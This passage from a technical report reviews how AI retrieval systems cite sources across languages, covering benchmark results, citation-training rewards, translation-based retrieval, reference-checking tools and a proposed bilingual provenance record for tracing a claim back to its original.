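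Two runs in each language have names beginning with "postcite", which suggests that the system wrote the report first and looked for citations afterwards. They were among the three worst in every language, with support between 9% and 27%, as one would expect if the system did work that way.

The two contests don't show that citations got worse between 2024 and 2025, because they used different articles and requests, and only RAGTIME had a strict model fill in thousands of missing judgments. The high NeuCLIR scores make it more plausible that those missing judgments lowered the RAGTIME scores. But the NeuCLIR figures may be unreliable too. For another measure, the share of citations that point to relevant documents, the overview's text gives the best score as about 0.3, while its tables show scores above 0.9. One of the two must be wrong, and if the tables have mislabelled columns, the support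 figures could also be affected.

### Existence and origin

These benchmarks are designed to test whether cited documents support the claims. They test whether the documents exist only in passing, because systems must cite documents from a fixed collection, and a program can look up each identifier. Most teams passed this check easily. The exception was Democritus University of Thrace, whose English-only reports cited three different documents on average, of which only 1.85 were in the English collection. The RAGTIME overview counts the rest as invalid but doesn't say whether the identifiers were made up or belonged to articles in other languages.

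Neither RAGTIME nor NeuCLIR tests whether a system cites the source it took a fact from. If a system took a fact from a Russian article and cited an English one that reports the same thing, the assessor would see only the English article and accept the citation. When Samuel and colleagues had a model search the documents that the RAGTIME systems had found, it marked dozens of them as matches for the average nugget. A system that learned a fact from one of these documents could cite any other and get full marks.

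The scores also don't distinguish a report that draws on three independent newspapers from one that draws on three copies of the same agency story. The RAGTIME collection records each article's identifier, text, web address and the date a crawler found it, but not whether the article is a translation of another article.

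## Whether citation training carries over to other languages and scripts

Much of the research on training models to cite uses English text, so the training may not help a model that has to cite a Bengali newspaper. How far it carries over depends on the skill. A model trained only on English is fairly good at telling which claims in other languages need a source. Automatic detectors can be used to check in several languages whether a passage supports an answer, though the main study trained its best detector on examples from every language it tested. The skill that matters most for provenance laundering is writing an answer with the right citations, and direct tests of that skill in languages outside the training data are hard to find.

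### Knowing that a claim needs a source

Wikipedia editors mark unsourced claims with a "citation needed" tag. Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages*, trained small models to spot such claims in 18 languages written in the Latin, Cyrillic and Armenian scripts. For example, a sentence giving London's economic output in 2019 needs a citation, but one about the plot of *Avatar* doesn't, because the film is obviously the source.

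The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 English claims to judge whether a claim needs a citation, then tested it in ten other languages. One version of the model feeds its internal state into a yes-or-no classifier, and another writes its answer as text. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash instructions, sometimes with four examples, but did not train them. Half of the 500 test claims in each language needed a citation, so guessing would score about 50%.

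| Language | Script | Classifier, English training only | Text version, English training only | Best prompted model | Classifier trained on the language itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | Latin | 75.2% | 74.4% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Indonesian | Latin | 71.7% | 66.9% | 63.2% | 75.6% |
| Albanian | Latin | 69.3% | 68.1% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Azerbaijani | Latin | 65.7% | 64.9% | 62.2% | 71.5% |
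| Ukrainian | Cyrillic | 64.9% | 60.5% | 55.6% | 72.0% |
| Uzbek | Latin | 64.7% | 71.1% | 67.2% | 57.7% |
| Bulgarian | Cyrillic | 64.4% | 62.5% | 63.0% | 53.5% |
| Macedonian | Cyrillic | 61.9% | 58.8% | 57.0% | 66.5% |
| Norwegian | Latin | 60.8% | 58.4% | 54.6% | 65.7% |
| Armenian | Armenian | 53.7% | 62.9% | 59.0% | 60.8% |

The English-trained classifier beat the prompted models in eight of the ten languages, even though the table reports only the best of eight prompting set-ups for each language. With only 500 claims per language, each score is uncertain by about four points either way, so the overall pattern is better evidence than the result for any single language. The two exceptions were Armenian and Uzbek, but Quaremba and colleagues count only Armenian, because the classifier overtook the prompted models in Uzbek after extra training (it reached 72.5% with 500 Uzbek examples).

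The text version had the same English training and scored 62.9% in Armenian, above the best prompted model, so the Armenian script doesn't explain the classifier's low score there. Similarity to English doesn't explain the scores either, since the classifier's second-lowest score is in Norwegian, a close relative of English that uses the same script.

The researchers also translated the English test claims into the ten languages, keeping the topics and labels the same. The English-trained Llama models scored up to 87% on these translations, compared with about 90% in English. Scores were only slightly lower for the low-resource group, which includes Armenian. Accuracy was 15 to 20 points lower on claims from each language's own Wikipedia. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from differences in what people write about and how they cite, rather than from the language or script. However,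 the translated claims may be unusually easy because they keep some of the style of the English originals.

Some of the loss may also come from the labels. The researchers counted a claim as not needing a citation if its paragraph had none. But German editors sometimes support several paragraphs with one citation at the end, so this rule mislabels the earlier paragraphs. Even a classifier trained on German reached only 66%.

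These scores are too low for unsupervised use, and a further test offers only limited reassurance. For each language, Quaremba and colleagues tested the classifiers trained on it with about 100 claims from random articles, after correcting the labels by hand. Accuracy ranged from 65% in Azerbaijani to 87% in English, and they conclude that the models generalise well. But nearly all of these claims needed a citation, so answering "yes" every time would have scored about 98% in Azerbaijani and 86% in English.

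A detector like this could have flagged the unsourced sentences in OKA's translated article on the French mobilisation of 1914, but not the page about the wrong families in the La Bourdonnaye draft, because it examines the claim and its context but not the source.

### Judging whether a source supports a claim

Muller and colleagues also used the human ratings they had collected in five languages for XOR-AttriQA to train and test automatic detectors. Each detector took a question, a short answer and a passage, and predicted whether the raters had accepted the passage as support for the answer. The table shows how often each detector was right.

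| Detector | Bengali | Finnish | Japanese | Russian | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple check for the answer's text in the passage | 87.1% | 85.6% | 90.4% | 87.5% | 88.6% |
| English entailment model, everything translated into English | 91.8% | 91.2% | 95.1% | 92.4% | 94.2% |
| Multilingual entailment model, trained on translated examples | 91.1% | 90.4% | 93.0% | 92.9% | 93.8% |
| PaLM 2 with four examples in the prompt | 91.5% | 87.4% | 92.0% | 90.5% | 90.6% |
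| PaLM 2 trained on 250 of the ratings | 92.3% | 92.6% | 96.4% | 94.5% | 94.8% |

Accuracy overstates how well the simple text check works, because most passages don't support the answer and a detector can score well by labeling most answers unsupported. The area under the ROC curve is a fairer measure. It is the chance that a detector ranks a random supported answer above a random unsupported one. The text check scored 77% to 88% on this measure, and the trained PaLM 2 scored 95% to 98%.

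PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, needed only 250 training examples. The same examples were not enough for mT5, an older multilingual model, which did worse than the text check in Bengali, Finnish and Russian.

However, the 250 examples covered all five languages, so the result doesn't show how PaLM 2 would do in a language missing from its training set. The English entailment model comes closer to testing this, but it received only English text because the researchers translated everything else. Its high scores show that translation can substitute for training in each language. To test an unseen language directly, researchers could use the existing ratings to train a detector on four of the languages and test it on the fifth, repeating this for each language in turn. PaLM 2 is long out of date, and newer models may well do better.

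#### Choosing a better passage

The team also used the English entailment model to choose which passage to show with each answer. When the system always showed the top-ranked passage from its search, that passage supported the answer in 25.8% of cases, averaged across the five languages. Letting the entailment model choose raised this to 36.8%. The maximum possible was 41.3%, because no passage supported the remaining answers.

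The share of supported answers rose most in Japanese, from 11.8% to 29.1%, and least in Telugu, from 23.3% to 30.3%. Muller and colleagues report an average gain of 55.9%, which is the mean of the five languages' percentage gains and is raised by the 146% gain in Japanese. The average share of supported answers rose by 43%.

This makes swapped sources less common, but the entailment model picks a passage only after the system has written the answer, so the reader may still get a stand-in source.

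### How models learn to write citations

The simplest training method is to show a model many answers with good citations and have it imitate them. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, generated 44,600 such examples automatically:

1. A language model reads a long document and writes a question and an answer.
2. A search uses the sentences of the answer to find matching passages in the document, and the model adds citations to those passages.
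3. The model narrows each citation down to the sentences that support the statement.
4. The researchers discard examples with too few citations.

Because the citations come after the answer, these examples teach a model to find support, not origin.

The resulting 8B model cited far better than the standard Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale that combines the completeness and relevance of citations, it scored 60.3 on a set of English questions, compared with 20.9 for the standard model, and 73.1 on a Chinese set, compared with 17.0. The Chinese result would show transfer only if the training examples contained no Chinese, which seems unlikely given that the team was Chinese and was building a bilingual benchmark.

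A citation marker such as "2" normally carries little information about the second document. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the marker's internal representation with the average of the document's token representations, and trains the model to pick the marker that fits what it is writing. On three English question sets, this improved citation quality by 5.8% on average over the best earlier method. It might work less well across scripts, because an English answer and a Bengali document share almost no tokens, but this would need testing.

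#### A reward worked through

Instead of imitating examples, a model can also learn from rewards for its own answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, scored answers like this:

reward = 0.2 × [(facts included − facts missed) + (supported sentences − unsupported ones) + (useful citations − useless ones)]

The facts come from a checklist for each question, and an entailment model checks the sentences and citations. Suppose someone asks about the village wells, and the checklist includes two facts, that the newspaper tested fifty wells and that thirty-one exceeded the limit. The model answering the question receives the *Swasthya Barta* report and the World Health Organization fact sheet. Its first sentence gives both figures and cites the report. Its second sentence says that arsenic can cause cancer and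 cites both documents. Only the fact sheet mentions cancer, so citing the report in the second sentence is useless.

| Part of the reward | Report cited for the wells | Fact sheet cited for the wells |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2 included: +0.4 | 2 included: +0.4 |
| Sentences | 2 supported: +0.4 | 1 supported, 1 not: 0 |
| Citations | 2 useful, 1 useless: +0.2 | 1 useful, 2 useless: −0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.2 |

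Swapping the source lowers the model's reward by 0.8 points, as the designers intend. But the reward depends on whether the entailment model can read the documents. That model belongs to a family whose best member is, according to Muller and colleagues, an English model. If it can't read the Bengali report, it will reject the correct citation, and the first answer will also get only 0.2. If the documents include an uncredited English translation, an answer that cites it will get the full 1.0. Training with this judge on documents in several languages could therefore teach a model to cite the uncredited translation instead of the original.

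This is a prediction from the formula, and nobody seems to have tested it. In the experiments, the method helped Llama 2 7B outscore ChatGPT on average across three English question sets. The experiments also included a question set the model hadn't seen in training, but it covers new specialist fields, not new languages.

#### Using the model as its own judge

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, did without an outside judge. Their reward measures how much the model itself relies on the sentences it cites:

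reward = log P(statement | cited sentences only) − log P(statement | everything except the cited sentences)

P is the probability that the model would write the statement. A citation scores well if the model would be likely to write the statement from the cited sentences alone and unlikely to write it without them. This score comes closer to the origin test than an entailment model does, because it measures what the model used. The researchers generated up to ten alternative citations for each statement and either kept the best or trained the model to prefer it.

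Together, the two methods raised the 8B *LongCite* model's average citation score from 73.8 to 79.1. Its score rose from 64.1 to 71.1 on the English question set mentioned above and from 73.7 to 80.3 on the Chinese one. The approach works in both languages, but the starting model had already learned to cite from the *LongCite* examples, and the questions for the new training came from the same collection.

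Copies cause trouble for this reward too. If the model has both the Bengali report and its English translation, removing one makes little difference because the other remains. Citing either alone therefore earns almost nothing, but citing both as if they were independent sources earns a lot. If the model also reads English better than Bengali, citing only the translation will earn more than citing only the original. These effects again follow from the formula, not from measurements.

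Models can learn unintended habits from rewards. Chuang and colleagues found that their preferred citations tended to be slightly longer than the rejected ones. When they didn't correct for this, the model learned to cite too much, and its score on the English set fell from 64.1 to 60.5. With the correction, the score rose to 71.5. A preference for documents in one language could develop in the same way, but a test in a single language wouldn't reveal it.

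#### Citing from memory

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CitePretrain*, trained models to cite documents without searching for them. The basic version adds the title after each document in the training text. The better version also uses another model to restate the facts in many ways, and trains the citing model to go from titles to facts and from facts to titles. This raised the share of correct citations by up to 30.2 percentage points over the basic version.

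The models can only output titles from the training collection, so they can't invent a source, but they can still pick the wrong one. A model that learned a fact from a Bengali document might not give that document's title when someone asks in English. An obvious extension would be to restate each fact in several languages while keeping the original title.

### From computer science to biomedicine

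The clearest evidence that citation training can carry over to unfamiliar material concerns academic fields. In *AttriCite*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a citation from a passage in a research paper and had a model search Semantic Scholar for the missing source. During training, the model received 1 point if it selected the paper originally cited and 0 otherwise, even if it selected another paper that supported the passage equally well.

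The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 350 computer science passages. Its accuracy on new computer science passages rose from 49.4% to 59.8%. On 143 biomedical passages, it rose from 42.9% to 54.1%, even though the training included no biomedicine. The biomedical result is less certain because the test was small and the three runs varied more, but the gain was at least comparable to that in computer science.

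Most of the improvement came from better searching. In computer science, the right paper appeared in the search results for 68.1% of passages after training, up from 58.6%. When it appeared, the model selected it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%.

That makes it doubtful that the result would extend to other languages. A searcher who moves from computer science to biomedicine needs new technical terms but can use the same language and database. Finding a Bengali source for an English passage may require searching in Bengali, in a database that may not list the work. The dataset also avoids this problem, because Choi and colleagues kept a passage only if a search using its own words found the cited paper among the top 20 results. An English passage that cites a book catalogued only in Bengali would usually fail this filter.

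Even if training carried over perfectly, it wouldn't replace good search. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared eight citation methods in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* and concluded that citation quality depended mainly on search, while fine-tuning added only incremental gains. On a set of factual claims, adding search to a model that cites as it writes raised its citation accuracy from 27% to 77%.

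### Language, script and web

A model trained to cite in English can fail to cite correctly in another language because it understands the language poorly, because the script causes technical problems, or because people writing online in that language have different writing and citation habits. Each of these causes has a different remedy.

Chuang and colleagues tested Anthropic's citation tool in early 2025 and found that it failed to split Chinese text into sentences properly. Its citations averaged about 800 tokens, far too long to be useful. When the researchers split the text themselves, the tool scored 93.2 on the Chinese question set, higher than on any of the English ones, so the model could evidently cite Chinese well once the text was split correctly.

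The Wikipedia study is the best evidence for the third problem. The English-trained models did almost as well on English claims after they were translated, but did worse on claims from each language's own Wikipedia. Citing a source for an answer is harder than deciding whether a claim needs one, though, so the relative size of these two effects could be different for citation.

Serbian would be a good language for separating the three, because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet and software can convert one to the other almost letter for letter. An experiment could train a model to cite in English only and then use four test sets:

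| Test set | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|
| English documents and questions | Starting point |
| The same material translated into Serbian, in Latin letters | Language |
| The same translations in Cyrillic letters | Script |
| Questions about articles first written in Serbian, in Cyrillic letters | Topics, writing style and citing habits |

The researchers would test the model before and after the English training and calculate, for each Serbian set:

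share carried over = gain on the Serbian set / gain on the English set

If training raised the English score from 40 to 70 and the score on one Serbian set from 30 to 50, two-thirds of the gain would have carried over. Comparing only the final scores would be misleading, because a model that reads Serbian poorly would start lower and might stay lower even if the training helped it just as much. The biomedical test of *AttriCite* fits this design, except that it measures carryover to another field instead of another language. The share of the gain that carried over was slightly above 1.

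The experiment should first give the model all the documents, so that search failures don't obscure the result, and then repeat the test with a live search. Some of the document sets should include both an original and an uncredited translation of it. Otherwise a model could learn to cite copies and still get a perfect score for support. Bilingual readers should check at least a sample of the citations, since an automatic judge might be worse at Serbian or Cyrillic.

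It would also be worth training separate models on languages other than English. Two studies of other tasks suggest that a poor result for English training wouldn't rule out transfer from other languages. In *M-ABSA* (2025), a study of sentiment analysis, some models trained on Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Russian or French did better in a third language than a model trained on English. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (2025), a study of detecting which model wrote a text, found that English training carried over worst. Russian training carried over much better, especially to languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

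The training could be fairly cheap. *AttriCite* used 350 passages, and *SelfCite* used 2,000 pairs of documents and questions. The bilingual readers would probably cost more.

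## Checks and repairs that have been tested

Developers can also improve citations without retraining the model. Translating search results into English makes answers somewhat more accurate, though the experiments scored only the answers, not the citations. Looking up references in a database corrects many of their errors, but none of the tests of this method reports results for non-English works. Keeping a record of each source in both languages would address provenance most directly, but nobody seems to have tested it.

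### Translating the documents first

Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2026) tested a method called CrossRAG in *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Question Answering Task*. CrossRAG searches Wikipedia in many languages, translates the five best passages into English with Google Translate, and has the model answer in the user's language. They compared this with giving the model untranslated passages, testing GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Command-R on questions in 16 languages.

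CrossRAG raised accuracy by 2.2 to 3.5 points on average, depending on the model. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. The table gives some of GPT-4o's results on one of the three question sets. It includes results for a variant that translated the passages into a language similar to the question's, such as Japanese for Korean questions, instead of English.

| Language of the question | Untranslated | Translated into English | Translated into a similar language |
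|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 41.3 | 49.6 | 42.9 |
| Thai | 26.3 | 33.4 | 30.2 |
| Japanese | 44.0 | 49.1 | 41.8 |
| Finnish | 60.4 | 65.3 | 55.2 |
| Spanish | 68.6 | 70.9 | 68.7 |
| Russian | 64.3 | 65.5 | 51.8 |
| English | 73.8 | 74.4 | 69.8 |

The last column suggests that putting everything into one language isn't enough, and that most of the benefit comes from that language being English.

Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that low-resource languages gain more. The Korean and Thai results fit this, but some of the paper's averages are inconsistent with each other. For Command-R, it reports gains of 3.4 points for high-resource languages and 5.0 for low-resource ones, but only 2.2 for all languages together.

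Translating the question and searching only the English Wikipedia worked less well. One Spanish question asked who wrote variations on "Campanita del lugar", a song to the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" (the expected answer was Mozart). Google Translate turned the title into "Tinkerbell of the Place", and the search returned articles about Peter Pan.

Translating passages risks obscuring provenance if the translation replaces the original in the record. About two-thirds of the passages CrossRAG found for Korean questions were already in Korean, but it translated them into English for a model that then answered in Korean. If such a system built its citations from the text given to the model, a Korean reader could get an English title for a Korean article. The paper's own examples also make the originals hard to find, because they print passages from the Chinese and Korean Wikipedias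 only in English and without article titles.

A system could avoid this by storing each passage's original text and address next to the translation. The model would read the translation, and the citation would point to the original. The CrossRAG experiments didn't test this.

### Labelling the translations

*Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* (Moon, Kim and Verma, 2025) presents QTT-RAG, a system that translates only passages that aren't already in the user's language. A language model then scores each translation from 0 to 5 for meaning, grammar and fluency, and the answering model receives these scores with the text.

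QTT-RAG usually improved answers in Korean, where it beat the team's own version of CrossRAG with all six models on both question sets. In Chinese, it beat CrossRAG with only three of the six. Only 5% of the passages for Chinese questions needed translating, so the translation quality scores could rarely make a difference.

The labels address a real problem, since one Finnish translation in the study turned an upper limit of 10,000 war criminals into "over 10,000". Rewriting passages instead, as DKM-RAG does, is riskier. Moon and colleagues checked 1,855 passages that DKM-RAG had processed and found that in 214 (11.5%) the rewriting had added names, places or dates that appeared in the question but not in the original.

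The system's instructions could still favour uncredited copies. They tell the model to trust documents originally written in the user's language most, and to use translations as a supplement. An uncredited English translation of the *Swasthya Barta* report would have no score because it is already in English, so the system would treat it as an original and give it priority over its own labelled translation of the Bengali text.

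### Looking up the bibliographic record

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), who had earlier studied dead links with Wong, examined the details of references. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and authors of 931 papers and asked for each reference in BibTeX, a common format for reference lists. All three models could search the web.

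The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the references were correct in every detail. Accuracy fell from 92.7% for famous papers to 65.0% for recent ones. The researchers suspect that a model often finds the right paper and then fills in the details from memory. They couldn't confirm this, because the companies' search tools don't show whether a detail came from a page or from the model.

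Their remedy is a program called clibib, which fetches the record that the publisher deposited. They tested it in two ways:

- **During writing:** the model searches the web, calls the program and writes the reference. For GPT-5 and Claude, this raised accuracy from 80.9% to 85.3%, but it spoiled 4.8% of the details that had been right.
- **After writing:** the model writes the reference first. The program then looks up the paper, and the model corrects its reference against the record. For all three models, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, and the share of fully correct references from 50.9% to 78.3%. Only 0.8% of correct details got worse.

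Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the better result to separating search from correction. That may be part of it, but checking afterwards was also an easier task, because the program took the paper's address or DOI from the benchmark's own data, while the model had to find the identifier itself during writing. Someone checking an unfamiliar reference also has to find the identifier, so everyday results would probably fall below 78.3%.

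The study covers only English-language venues and leaves non-Latin scripts to future work, but even names in Latin letters caused problems. The main results compare only the first author's surname. When the researchers required all surnames to match, 310 references were no longer marked correct. In 27% of these cases, the only problem was formatting, such as the position of "Ó" in "Ó Séaghdha".

Translated titles would cause more trouble, as they would in Naser's audit. The program rejects a record if its title shares too few words with the title it is searching for. If a Greek work were cited only by an English title, the program would reject the correct record and keep the model's version.

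### False alarms

A reference checker is useful only if it flags bad references and passes most good ones. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that one tool flagged 94 of 100 references known to be invented. The test included no real references, so a tool that flagged everything would have scored 100.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, such as wrong authors or unverifiable titles, and none in the other 71.

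| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Wrongly flagged references would be a bigger problem in ordinary papers, where invented references are much rarer. Zhao and colleagues estimated that in 2025, about 4 in 1,000 references in arXiv papers (0.39%) were invented. If RefChecker performed there as it did in this test, then out of every 1,000 references it would catch nearly all 4 invented ones but also flag about 505 good ones. The test covered only three documents, and Badalova and Mayr don't report which languages the references were in.

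Many false alarms about fabricated citations come from extracting references from PDFs. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) corrects his earlier claim that 17% of citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. This time he took the references from the papers' source files and checked the doubtful ones with help from an AI assistant. He found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 939 citations he had originally called phantoms matched a fabricated reference.

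The 13 fabrications were also hard to catch. Nine were what İlter calls chimeras, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One chimera used the correct arXiv identifier for the "Self-Refine" paper but added "with GPT-4" to the title and invented the authors. An automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, and İlter found the other seven by reading the entries.

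His new method counts a reference as "not found" only if every search finished without a match. If any search failed or the entry contained too little text, the reference counts as "not checked", so a failed lookup is never treated as evidence that a work doesn't exist. For works in other languages, a checker would also need to search for the original title in a catalogue that covers the language before counting a reference as not found.

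### Searching for a paper that fits

A correct bibliographic record doesn't show that the work supports the claim. Asking a model whether it does is one way to check, but this can reject too many correct citations. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o accepted no wrong citations, but accepted only 16% to 17% of correct ones when given the abstracts and 36% to 38% when given the full papers.

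In CiteGuard, as in *AttriCite*, a model searches Semantic Scholar for the source missing from a passage. The model can retrieve more of the surrounding text and search the text of papers as well as their titles and abstracts. An editor could compare the suggested source with the citation in the draft.

On 130 computer science passages, the best version matched the author's citation 68.1% of the time, compared with 69.2% for people. The version using GPT-4o scored 45.1%, about 10 points more than the earlier system CiteAgent.

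There is little evidence that CiteGuard works in other fields. On 20 biomedical passages, it averaged 28.3% over three runs and CiteAgent averaged 26.6%, a difference of one answer in 60. CiteGuard's accuracy also depends heavily on its database, falling from 68.1% to 43.1% when the team replaced Semantic Scholar with arXiv's more limited search. The paper reports no test on non-English works and names better coverage of them as future work. A tool that searches only Semantic Scholar presumably couldn't find a report in a small Bengali newspaper.

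CiteGuard also can't establish where a claim came from. Human judges often accepted its alternative suggestions as at least as good as the author's citation. Choi and colleagues rightly count this as a success for anyone who wants more reading. But if a writer cites one of these suggestions instead of the source they used, the citation no longer shows where they got the claim.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

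A model can add citations as it writes, or finish the answer first and then look for sources. Saxena and colleagues compared the two approaches on four datasets and had two library experts judge samples of the results.

| Human judgment | Citing while writing | Adding citations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Answers whose claims all had support | 69% | 78% |
| Answers with an invalid citation | 41% | 37% |

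The paper calls the second measure "citation hallucination", but it counts citations to real sources outside the dataset's reference collection as failures, along with citations to invented works.

Based on their results, Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the text is written for most high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision matters most. On a set of factual claims, the most precise method of citing while writing scored 94% for citation correctness but included only 27% of the expected sources. The best method of adding citations afterwards scored 77% for correctness and included 74% of the expected sources.

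The evidence for this recommendation is weaker than it appears. The averages combine different methods for each approach, and one result conflicts with the paper's conclusion that search matters most for citation quality. On the ALCE question set, adding citations afterwards scored 88% without a search and 34% with one, and the paper doesn't explain why. In the NeuCLIR pilot, the runs that seem to have added their citations afterwards were among the worst. The new study gives no breakdown by language.

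Citing while writing can record where a claim came from, an advantage that these scores don't measure. A later search can find documents that support the claim, but it can't show which one the claim came from. Citing while writing doesn't guarantee the right source either, because a model can still cite a document it didn't use. A system could combine the two methods by logging the documents it used and then checking each citation against that log.

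### Keeping a record in both languages

None of these tools produces a reference that lets a reader follow a claim back through a translation. The table shows what such a reference could contain for the invented newspaper report.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original title | গ্রামের ৩১টি নলকূপে অতিরিক্ত আর্সেনিক |
| Transliteration | Grāmera 31ṭi nalakūpe atirikta ārsenika |
| Translated title | "Excess arsenic in 31 of the village's tube wells" |
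| Supporting passage | পরীক্ষা করা ৫০টি নলকূপের মধ্যে ৩১টিতে আর্সেনিকের মাত্রা আইনি সীমার বেশি। |
| Translation of the passage | "Of the 50 tube wells tested, 31 have arsenic levels above the legal limit" (machine translation, checked by a Bengali speaker) |
| Link | The article's address and a dated archive copy |
| Intermediate source | An uncredited English translation, with its address |

The original title and the transliteration make the report easier to find in catalogues. The passage lets any Bengali speaker check the claim without reading the whole article.

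Existing citation rules cover parts of this problem. American Psychological Association (APA) style gives the original title followed by an English translation in brackets, but it transliterates titles in other alphabets, so the original script is lost. The *Chicago Manual of Style* allows the original script after the transliteration. Both have a way to cite a source the writer knows only through another work, such as APA's "as cited in".

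English Wikipedia allows sources in any language but prefers English ones of equal quality and relevance. Editors who quote a non-English source must add a translation, and in a dispute others can ask for the original passage. Under a separate guideline, editors should say where they read something, which would cover the intermediate source. Citation templates have separate fields for the original script, the transliteration, the translated title, a quotation and an archive link. However, the preference for English could lead an editor to cite an uncredited translation instead of the original if they mistake it for independent reporting of equal quality.

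For software, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a standard called PROV in 2013. It describes the history of a document in terms of entities (such as texts), activities (such as translating) and agents (the people or programs responsible). The history of the arsenic claim might look like this:

- wasDerivedFrom(English page, Bengali report)
- wasDerivedFrom(assistant's answer, English page)
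- hadPrimarySource(assistant's answer, Bengali report)

PROV can store this chain but can't discover it. If the website hides that it translated the report, a system that finds only the English page can record just the second line.

These practices are sensible, but no study seems to have tested whether bilingual records or PROV reduce false sources in AI answers. A simple experiment could give bilingual readers the same answers with ordinary references and with full records, then compare how many false sources they find and how long they take.

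### Checking one sentence

Suppose an assistant writes, "Thirty-one of the village's fifty wells contain more arsenic than the law allows", and cites an English web page. Tracing the claim could take four steps, because the origin test has a near and a far version.

1. **Does the source exist?** The checker opens the link and compares the title and author with the reference. If the link is dead, the checker looks for an archive copy and searches for the title in its original script. This step catches fabricated sources, including chimeras if the checker compares every detail. Here the page exists.

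2. **Does it support the sentence?** The checker reads the page itself, not the assistant's summary or translation of it, and compares the numbers, names and qualifications. This catches swapped sources. In a real case from Moon and colleagues, someone asked when Gwisil Boksin died, and the search returned a passage on the death of Rumer Godden on 8 November 1998. DKM-RAG's rewritten version gave that date for Gwisil Boksin. A checker who read only the rewritten passage would have accepted the answer. Here the English page does give both figures, thirty-one and fifty.

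3. **Did the assistant get the claim there?** The checker needs the system's log for this, so usually only the operator can do it. If the page isn't among the documents that the assistant received, it is a stand-in. If it is, the operator can remove it and run the question again. When the figure stays, another document or the model's memory may have supplied it. Here the log lists the page, and the figure disappears without it.

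4. **Where did the page get it?** The page has no reporter's name and doesn't explain who tested the wells. The checker translates its key phrases into Bengali, searches for them with the two figures, and finds the *Swasthya Barta* report, published a week earlier with details of the tests. The English page follows it sentence by sentence. This step catches derivative copies.

The Bengali report now includes a correction from thirty-one to thirteen, so the assistant's sentence is wrong even though its citation passed the first three steps.
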